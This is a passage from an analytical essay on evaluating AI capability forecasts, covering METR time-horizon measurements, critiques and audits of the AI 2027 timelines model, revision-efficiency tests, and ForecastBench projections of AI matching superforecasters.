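| Cotra: 24 hours, range 15 to 40 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 1.76 |
| Doubling every 7 months: 18 hours | 1.15 | 1.53 | 2.47 |
| Doubling every 4 months: 48 hours | 0.26 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| No change: 5 hours | 3.00 | 3.38 | 4.32 |

Cotra's forecast was a compromise between the seven-month and four-month trends. At 40 hours, it was more accurate than the seven-month trend (skill 0.62) but less accurate than the four-month trend (skill −0.65). Both trends were reasonable baselines in January, so whether her forecast counts as skillful depends on which one the evaluator had picked.

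On 5 March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. Measured in doublings, 49 hours is midway between her January median of 24 hours and 100 hours, so any outcome below 49 would be closer to the January median. Because Cotra published her revision and her reasons ten months before the deadline, an auditor can score the two forecasts separately.

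### Error in the outcome

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval extends beyond Cotra's whole range at both ends. If Opus 4.6 had still held the record in December, her score would have been 0.74 at the central estimate, 1.92 at the bottom of the interval and 1.16 at the top. It would have been 0.19 if the true horizon were 24 hours, so even an evaluator who had METR's measurement could not have told whether her forecast was excellent or poor.

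The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4.

METR's March note also measured how much the analyst's choices matter:

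| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use a different reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Leading models fall by about 30%, but perhaps by as little as 0% or as much as 60% |

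In the second row, a model that never failed an easy task would get a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6, even though it would be the better model. Opus 4.6's few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, which pushes its 50% point towards longer tasks. METR had also made a fitting mistake that inflated recent models' horizons in a similar way. It corrected the mistake on 3 March, which lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%.

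Most of these changes stay inside the published interval, and METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Besides the curve, results on individual tasks are evidence for long horizons. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Nearly all of Cotra's range lies above 16 hours, so for six months her question could not be resolved reliably. The November update added longer tasks, but it also changed the measure after Cotra's forecast and before the outcome. Resolution criteria for a question like this need to specify how to handle such a change and whether METR's central estimate determines the result.

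### How much wider the ranges should be

A forecast of a published estimate has to allow for both uncertainty about progress and measurement error. Cotra's range implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings of the time horizon, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies 0.93, if each is treated as a bell curve in doublings. The measurement alone was therefore more uncertain than her whole forecast. If her range covered only the true horizon, adding the measurement error would give a 60% range of about 12 to 50 hours for METR's published figure.

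METR's full interval is probably too wide for a forecast on an unchanged task set. It describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but two models tested on the same tasks share much of the error. When METR replaces many of the tasks, as it did in November, a width close to the full interval is appropriate.

Saks (2026), in the self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, wants wider ranges for another reason. Saks builds trading systems. In that field, someone can test 200 strategies on past prices and report only the best, whose past returns will look excellent even if all 200 are worthless. A forecaster who tries several starting dates and curves before publishing a trend has done some of the same searching, but the usual interval isn't widened to reflect this. Saks's "Deflated Capability Forecast" widens the interval based on how many statistical models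 the forecaster tried.

Before doing the calculation, Saks publicly predicted that it would widen the interval of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection by a factor of at least 2.3. The calculated factor was 1.285. Applied to Cotra's range for illustration, a factor of 1.285 gives about 13 to 46 hours, and a factor of 2.3 gives about 8 to 78 hours.

Saks reports the failure prominently and blames an overconfident guess, not the method. But a prediction about the size of the factor doesn't test the method. A rolling-origin test could, by checking whether the widened ranges contain later outcomes as often as they should. The calculation also requires the number of models a forecaster tried, which Saks admits published forecasts rarely disclose. And it assumes stable, independent returns, an assumption borrowed from finance that AI progress doesn't satisfy.

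### Two reanalyses of METR's data

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range, except that 30-minute tasks in METR's set are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

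They tested their estimates with proper scoring rules. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted successes and failures in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been predicted. One of the scores measures the accuracy of the horizon directly. At the 50% level, the penalty is 0.5 whenever the model fails a task shorter than its estimated horizon or solves a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure below the horizon and 0.2 for a success above it. Their versions did better than a method closely related to METR's on all 12 combinations of score and weighting.

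Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the current record, but it affects the choice of starting date. On METR's newer task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes the easy range, so part of its speed may reflect METR's tasks rather than faster progress.

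Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting ability into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length. Nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and difficulty stays the same beyond about 30 hours, where the older tasks ended. If it flattens again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models. If it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

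The other reanalysis concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction for noise lowers them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

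An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time can be reliable even when the levels are not. That helps in forecasting the pace of progress, but not in settling a question about a level. Dividing or multiplying 40 hours by 2.3 gives 17 or 92 hours, so Cotra's range could comfortably contain the true value or miss it by more than a factor of two.

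ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, long tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the trend would understate growth. Checking this would require data on who did which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

### Time horizons and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built on this measure greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use by their own staff. For the same models, the 80% horizons that Naam derives from METR's measure are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam derives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177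 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's composite index into METR horizons, not from a METR measurement, so the figure includes the conversion's error. It is also an 80% horizon, which METR considers less well founded than the 50% one, and it lies in a range where METR distrusted its own measurements before November.

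Still, conversion error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and METR's own caveats give reason to expect one. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from people new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often finish a 2-hour task in much less time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and Naam's ratios fall within that range. The objection applies most strongly to the view that a 40-hour horizon means AI can take over a week of somebody's job.

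The November update gives similar evidence. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If real work always lags METR's measure by a factor of 33, it follows the same trend five doublings later, which is a delay of 18 months at the current pace or about three years at the old one. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the trend in METR's tasks is a poor guide to the trend in real work, and forecasters can't fix this by applying a constant correction.

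Four months of data from one company can't establish this. Staff may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the models, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improve. Some real tasks may also be impossible as written, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no system can succeed at more than 80% of them.

Cotra's forecast was about the kind of task in METR's set, so Naam's figures do not change her score. A forecast about real work needs to be scored against results from real work. A company could supply those results by setting aside a fixed sample of past assignments, recording how long each took an employee and which ones proved impossible, and testing every new model on the sample.

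## AI 2027 and its revised timelines

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by the end of the year. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wrote the story because it knew of no good scenario that followed events from beginning to end.

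AI 2027 gives an evaluator more to check than most AI forecasts do. Its team also published a statistical model of the timing, with its code, and later audited the story's numbers.

### The timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder". A system meets this definition if the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Only the company could check most of these conditions, and Lifland and Jurkovic don't specify who would judge whether they had been met.

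The first method, time horizon extension, has five steps:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for the best model in March 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median is 1.5 months of work. Lifland's is 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.
3. Choose how fast the horizon doubles. The median is 4.5 months for the first doubling. Lifland gives a 45% chance that later doublings take equally long, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before ("superexponential" growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more.
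4. Add about four months to make the system cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they have released.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

A computer repeats these steps many times with values drawn from the forecasters' ranges, which produces a distribution of dates.

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts with a forecast of when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that test and real work, such as handling very large codebases and working without automatic feedback. At the 2024 rate of progress, the median estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months for Lifland and 74.6 months for FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

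| Median date for a superhuman coder (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjusting for other factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row gives each forecaster's actual prediction. Lifland set his date two or three years later than the models' output, mostly by judgement, so an evaluator should score the models and the forecaster separately.

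A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that methods like the second have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. Lifland and Jurkovic do include a gap for unknown obstacles, with median estimates of 3 months from Jurkovic, 5.5 from Lifland and 14.7 from FutureSearch.

### titotal's critique

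In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The most serious objection concerned superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

(T/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of how long it was in March 2025 or how long it must be for a superhuman coder. The table shows how little these inputs affect the result. It assumes 2,000 working hours in a year and does not account for AI speeding up research.

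| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Months if doublings take equally long | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting point. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035. The starting point therefore considerably affected the forecast as a whole but barely changed its earliest and most striking part. The original model also gave the 10% figure no uncertainty, although it was one of the numbers that most influenced the result.

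titotal then fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

In another test, which needs no new data, titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI assistance had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the 3% to 30% its authors believed. Lifland and Jurkovic corrected a related bug in December 2025. The code had interpolated the whole speed-up instead of only the part above 1. Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87, and this error made the model's median about nine months earlier. The backward run had exposed a symptom of the bug, because the speed-up fell to about 0.6, while under the intended formula it can't fall below 1 at any past date.

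titotal also found that the RE-Bench curve in the write-up did not feed into the simulation, which used the forecasters' own dates. The authors said the curve had informed those dates. When titotal fitted the curve without assuming a maximum score, it levelled off at about 0.5, as if AI had almost stopped improving. The authors rejected that fit because human reference solutions already scored 1, and they were right, since AI reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

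The last major complaint was about a graph in *AI 2027* that illustrated the forecast with a rising curve of time horizons. Alexander, who co-wrote the story, and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph with new AI systems added. The forecasting model did not generate the curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the curve was unrepresentative when he compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does.

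### The "least bad" defence

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They also agreed that they should have explained in the write-up that even the "exponential" case accelerates once AI speeds up research.

The AI 2027 forecasters held their ground on the main points. No data exist for several factors they consider important, so they preferred to estimate those factors by judgement rather than leave them out. They called their timelines model the "least bad" available, said publishing it let others see and criticise their reasoning, and invited critics to build a better one. titotal declined to offer an alternative, saying any such model would be very shaky.

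Publishing the model exposed it to criticism that led to changes. The forecasters first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, then edited the reply to say that it might. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. But calling the model "least bad" is a claim about relative accuracy, which the forecasters could have tested against a simple baseline.

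The baseline is METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, that trend gives 0.9 hours in April 2026. The model gives 1.9 hours with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and 2.4 hours in its superexponential version, both before any speed-up from AI. METR's result for the Mythos preview, released that month, was 3.1 hours, so the superexponential version was closest. The constant 4.5-month doubling would have been closest to the previous record of 1.5 hours. METR's long-run trend did worst in both comparisons.

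The model's short-range assumptions therefore beat the simplest alternative, although METR changed its tasks in between and a single new AI model changed which forecast did better. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the superhuman coder forecast, which depends on the required horizon, because Lifland's 80% range for that horizon spans a factor of more than 10,000.

### The authors' audit

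In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 and published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome. They expressed each result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65% of the story's and judged most qualitative predictions on schedule.

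| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 for OpenAI |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the model | Pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | Pace of 1 | 0.66 |

The last two rows use the same measurements. Time horizons grew on schedule compared with the model but a third too slowly compared with the graph, so an archived forecast has to include the exact curve that an auditor will use.

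Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than AI 2027 predicted, but the size of the shortfall depends on how many attempts a model gets. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13 points from a starting score of 72%. The audit used a score of 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted rise. However, the 72% appears to be OpenAI's multiple-attempt figure for o3. The model that scored 74.5% reached about 80% with several attempts in parallel, so on a like-for-like comparison the gain was 62% of the predicted rise.

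The averaging method also affects the result. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. AI Futures Project averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and also reported the results of the alternatives. The last column below applies each pace to the 21 months between the story's publication and the start of 2027, when the story's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence begins.

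| Method of averaging | Pace | The start of 2027 in the story becomes |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest version | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest version | 66% | November 2027 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The forecasters averaged by category because they consider AI's abilities a better guide to its progress than the amount of computing power. That is a sensible reason, but they gave it in the same post as the results. If they had fixed the method in April 2025, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the results influenced it.

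The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress on the measure that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up software research, was only 17% of the predicted pace. One of the story's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

Part of that 17% came from an error about the starting point. AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that AI 2027 came out before a METR study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The group then lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for early 2025. By that estimate, AI tools took most of a year to reach the scenario's starting point. A single multiplier can't separate a wrong starting point from slow growth, so an auditor should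 report the two separately.

By July, preliminary new data had raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. In August, AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, but it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so some of the change may come from the new set of questions. The August audit reported clear misses. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had shown no progress, and China had apparently not merged its AI projects, a step it takes in the story in mid-2026.

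### What a pace multiplier leaves out

A pace multiplier lets evaluators assess a forecast early, when its main outcome may still be years away, and it combines measures with different units. Like EIA's count of projections that were too high, it also shows the direction of the errors.

An average of pace multipliers does not measure accuracy, because it can hide large errors when they fall in opposite directions. Suppose progress is half as fast as predicted on one measure and twice as fast on another. The multipliers are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that progress is ahead of schedule. The geometric mean treats the two errors as equal and opposite and gives exactly 1, the same result as two perfect predictions.

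The multiplier is also not a proper score, because it ignores probabilities. A forecaster who was nearly certain of the story's path and one who gave it a 5% chance get the same multiplier. Forecasters who want to look cautious can also publish a slower path than they believe in, then report that reality is ahead of it. AI 2027 could have allowed proper scoring by giving a median and an 80% range for each measure, which an auditor could score with the weighted interval score.

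### The most likely year and the median year

By the time AI 2027 came out, the date in its story was earlier than its authors' medians. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move this fast, and said Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The story's date was close to the authors' mode, the single year they considered most likely.

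In a forecast of an event's date, the mode usually comes before the median. The event can't happen earlier than today, but it can be delayed by decades, so the distribution has a long late tail. Suppose a forecaster's median is five years away and the 80% range runs from 2 to 12.5 years. If the distribution is lognormal, the shape that Lifland and Jurkovic mostly used, its mode is three years away, and the event has a 24% chance of happening by then.

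If this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the event will come after the mode about three times out of four. An auditor who mistook the mode for the median would expect this only half the time, and would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was too optimistic.

The difference between the median and the peak grows when a scenario strings together many steps. Lifland's estimates for six of the seven gaps in the second method are lognormal. Their medians add up to 24.5 months, but their peaks add up to only four. For cost and speed, for example, the median is 6.9 months and the peak is at about three weeks. A scenario in which every step took its most likely time would therefore be extremely fast, even if every estimate were right. *AI 2027* was not built this mechanically, but any scenario assembled from plausible next steps has some of this bias.

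The authors should therefore have expected a pace below 100%. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median of 2030, taken as mid-2030, was 63 months after publication, which implies a pace of 37%. Jurkovic's median of 2028 implies 59%, and FutureSearch's of 2033 implies 23%. The audit found a pace of 65%, faster than all three. If the pace so far is a good guide, the forecasters' medians were too late, although the story looked too early. That is a large assumption, because a forecaster with a late median may expect an obstacle that hasn't appeared yet.

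Newspapers confused the two measures in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that outlets including The Guardian and The Independent compared the old mode, 2027, with the output of the new model, and so exaggerated the delay. It accepts some blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

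The mode and the median of a forecast can move in opposite directions. Between April and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier while his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028, so a journalist could have reported that his forecast had moved either earlier or later.

### Nineteen months of revisions

AI 2027's forecasters have kept dated records of their changing views, including several that embarrassed them. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

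| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model; the study of slower programmers |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Discussion with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the story; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
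| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating progress |
| November 2026 | Earlier | Earlier | METR's estimate of AI's effect on research |

The new model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April 2025 model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay. METR's newer results had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. An impressive new AI model also led him to cut the horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

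The second change is harder to evaluate because the required horizon is a judgement about what reaching a milestone will take, whereas a faster doubling time is an estimate from data that other people can repeat. Cutting the required horizon by two-thirds removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. An auditor would need both parts of the revision to learn later which was right.

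The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

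Their own model had done badly: in August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If that speed-up is counted as having happened, the forecast has a Brier score above 0.92 and a logarithmic score above 3.2, though it looked only three months ahead. But the outcome is a rough estimate. Raising METR's central figure of 2 to the power of 0.8 gives 1.74, and doing the same to the ends of its range gives 1.2 and 2.4. If the true speed-up is near 1.2, the August forecast may have been reasonable and the November revision too large.

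Lifland and colleagues made one of their new forecasts by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is the right way to update if the model was sound and events were unusual, but if the model was wrong, the few simulations they kept may have matched for the wrong reasons. They suspect the model was wrong and list possible causes. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

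### Testing the revisions themselves

An evaluator can learn something from a series of revisions before the event happens. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test based on a simple idea: a forecaster who expects to move a forecast earlier next month should move it now. Successive revisions of a well-made forecast should therefore be unpredictable from earlier ones. If rₜ is the latest revision and rₜ₋₁ the one before, the evaluator fits

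rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + error

Both a and b should be close to zero. A positive b means the forecaster reacts too slowly and spreads one piece of news over several updates, while a negative b means the forecaster overreacts and then reverses part of the change.

After April 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved later three times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. Four of the five pairs of neighbouring revisions go in the same direction, but this is only weak evidence of slow reaction, because at least four pairs would match 19% of the time if each direction were a coin toss. The sizes of the first five revisions give an estimate for b of 0.31, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 2.4, which is compatible with extreme slowness, extreme overreaction and perfect efficiency. Lifland's revisions follow much the same pattern, but they add little evidence because the two forecasters share a model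 and most of their data.

Medians also complicate the test because they normally drift somewhat later while an event hasn't happened, and this predictable drift doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year and a median date five years away. If a year passes without it, the median is still five years away, so it has moved one year later. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026, which is too much for this effect alone.

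The longer record suggests more strongly that the forecasters reacted slowly. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. All five revisions moved it earlier, by 29 years in total. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022 without ever moving later. However, some of the early dates were reconstructed from vague statements, and people whose expected dates had moved steadily later would have been less likely to write *AI 2027*.

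A test needs about 29 pairs of neighbouring revisions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between them. At one update a quarter, collecting them would take more than seven years. The forecast would also have to keep predicting the same thing throughout, and this one has not. Its main coding milestone changed from the superhuman coder to an "automated coder", which exists when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August 2026 the forecasters also announced that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which only some of them had assumed before. Like EIA's assumption that laws will not change, this condition means that a government-imposed slowdown would make the forecast void instead of wrong.

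The dates forecast for related milestones also have to stay consistent through each revision. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median was November 2028 for AGI and December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. AGI, meaning an AI as good as top experts at virtually everything, should include a superhuman researcher, so its date should not be earlier. The gap is only a month and could have come from adjusting the two dates separately.

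A probability for a fixed deadline suits the revision test better than a median does. According to the same reader, Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23% in August, and the authors' range in November was 35% to 65%. If AGI arrives by then, the August forecast will get a Brier score of 0.59, and the low and high ends of the November range will get 0.42 and 0.12. If it does not, the August forecast will get 0.05, and the low and high ends of the November range will get 0.12 and 0.42.

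## The projected date at which AI matches the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also uses ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, to project when AI systems will forecast as well as superforecasters, and it publishes the date with a 95% interval. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had probably reached that level. The timing fell inside every interval it had published, but the projection is hard to score because the institute had not said beforehand what would count as matching superforecasters.

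### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks. Half are data questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and riot counts. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight.

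The human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Over nine days, 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions. Each started with 20 of the questions, working alone. About halfway through, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. The median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best AI model of the time.

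AI systems have since answered thousands of questions that those superforecasters never saw. If the new questions were easier, raw Brier scores would make the AI systems look too good by comparison. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). The adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score, then adds a constant so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

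The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market gave 90% to an event that didn't happen, which scores 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, so the adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17 before the constant is applied. That is an excellent result because the forecaster was less wrong than the market.

Data questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from forecasters who answered more than one set. Here is an invented example:

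| Forecaster | Brier score, 2024 questions | Brier score, 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | – |
| Older AI model | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Newer AI model | – | 0.17 |

The older model did 0.05 worse in 2025, so the 2025 questions appear to be 0.05 harder. Subtracting this from the newer model's 0.17 gives 0.12, which matches the superforecasters' score, although they and the newer model answered none of the same questions. The method assumes that the older model was equally good in both years. If it did worse partly because its training data had aged, the adjustment overstates the newer model's skill. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent recalculation of the market scores, the institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate more than a year after their training data ends.

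### Extending a line to the human score

In October 2025 the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models over time. The line falls by 0.016 a year and reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026. The institute has updated the projection several times since. The last column shows how late each projected date would be if AI reached parity in July 2026.

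| Published | Projected parity | 95% interval | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | 4 |
| January 2026 | October 2026 | December 2025 to September 2027 | 3 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | 8 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | 10 |

These forecasts got worse as the event approached, whereas forecasts usually improve. Between October and March, the gap between the best AI and the superforecasters narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017, less than half the pace of the trend. A fitted line could not have predicted the faster progress that followed.

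The last two rows use the same data. In March the Forecasting Research Institute adopted the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. As with benchmark percentages, the projection depends on the scale, and this change moved the date by two months. The institute first described the index as strictly proper, but published a correction after a reader pointed out that on a single question it amounts to absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

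Unlike most AI forecasters, the institute gave an interval, updated it regularly, and published its data and code, which let Dominus recompute the scores. It also stated that the intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line and assume that progress stays linear. Even with these limits, the intervals are about two years wide, so containing July 2026 was not a demanding test.

In October, Bastani and colleagues projected parity with the superforecasters on market questions in March 2026 and on data questions in June 2026, but overall parity only five months later, in November. A single system that matched the superforecasters on both halves would match them overall. The later overall date can still be consistent with the other two, because different models led on the two halves and overall parity requires one system to do well on both.

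Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the LEAP panel's median forecasts, published in February 2026, of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. If the July result counts, the straight-line projection was much closer than any of these medians.

### "Statistically indistinguishable"

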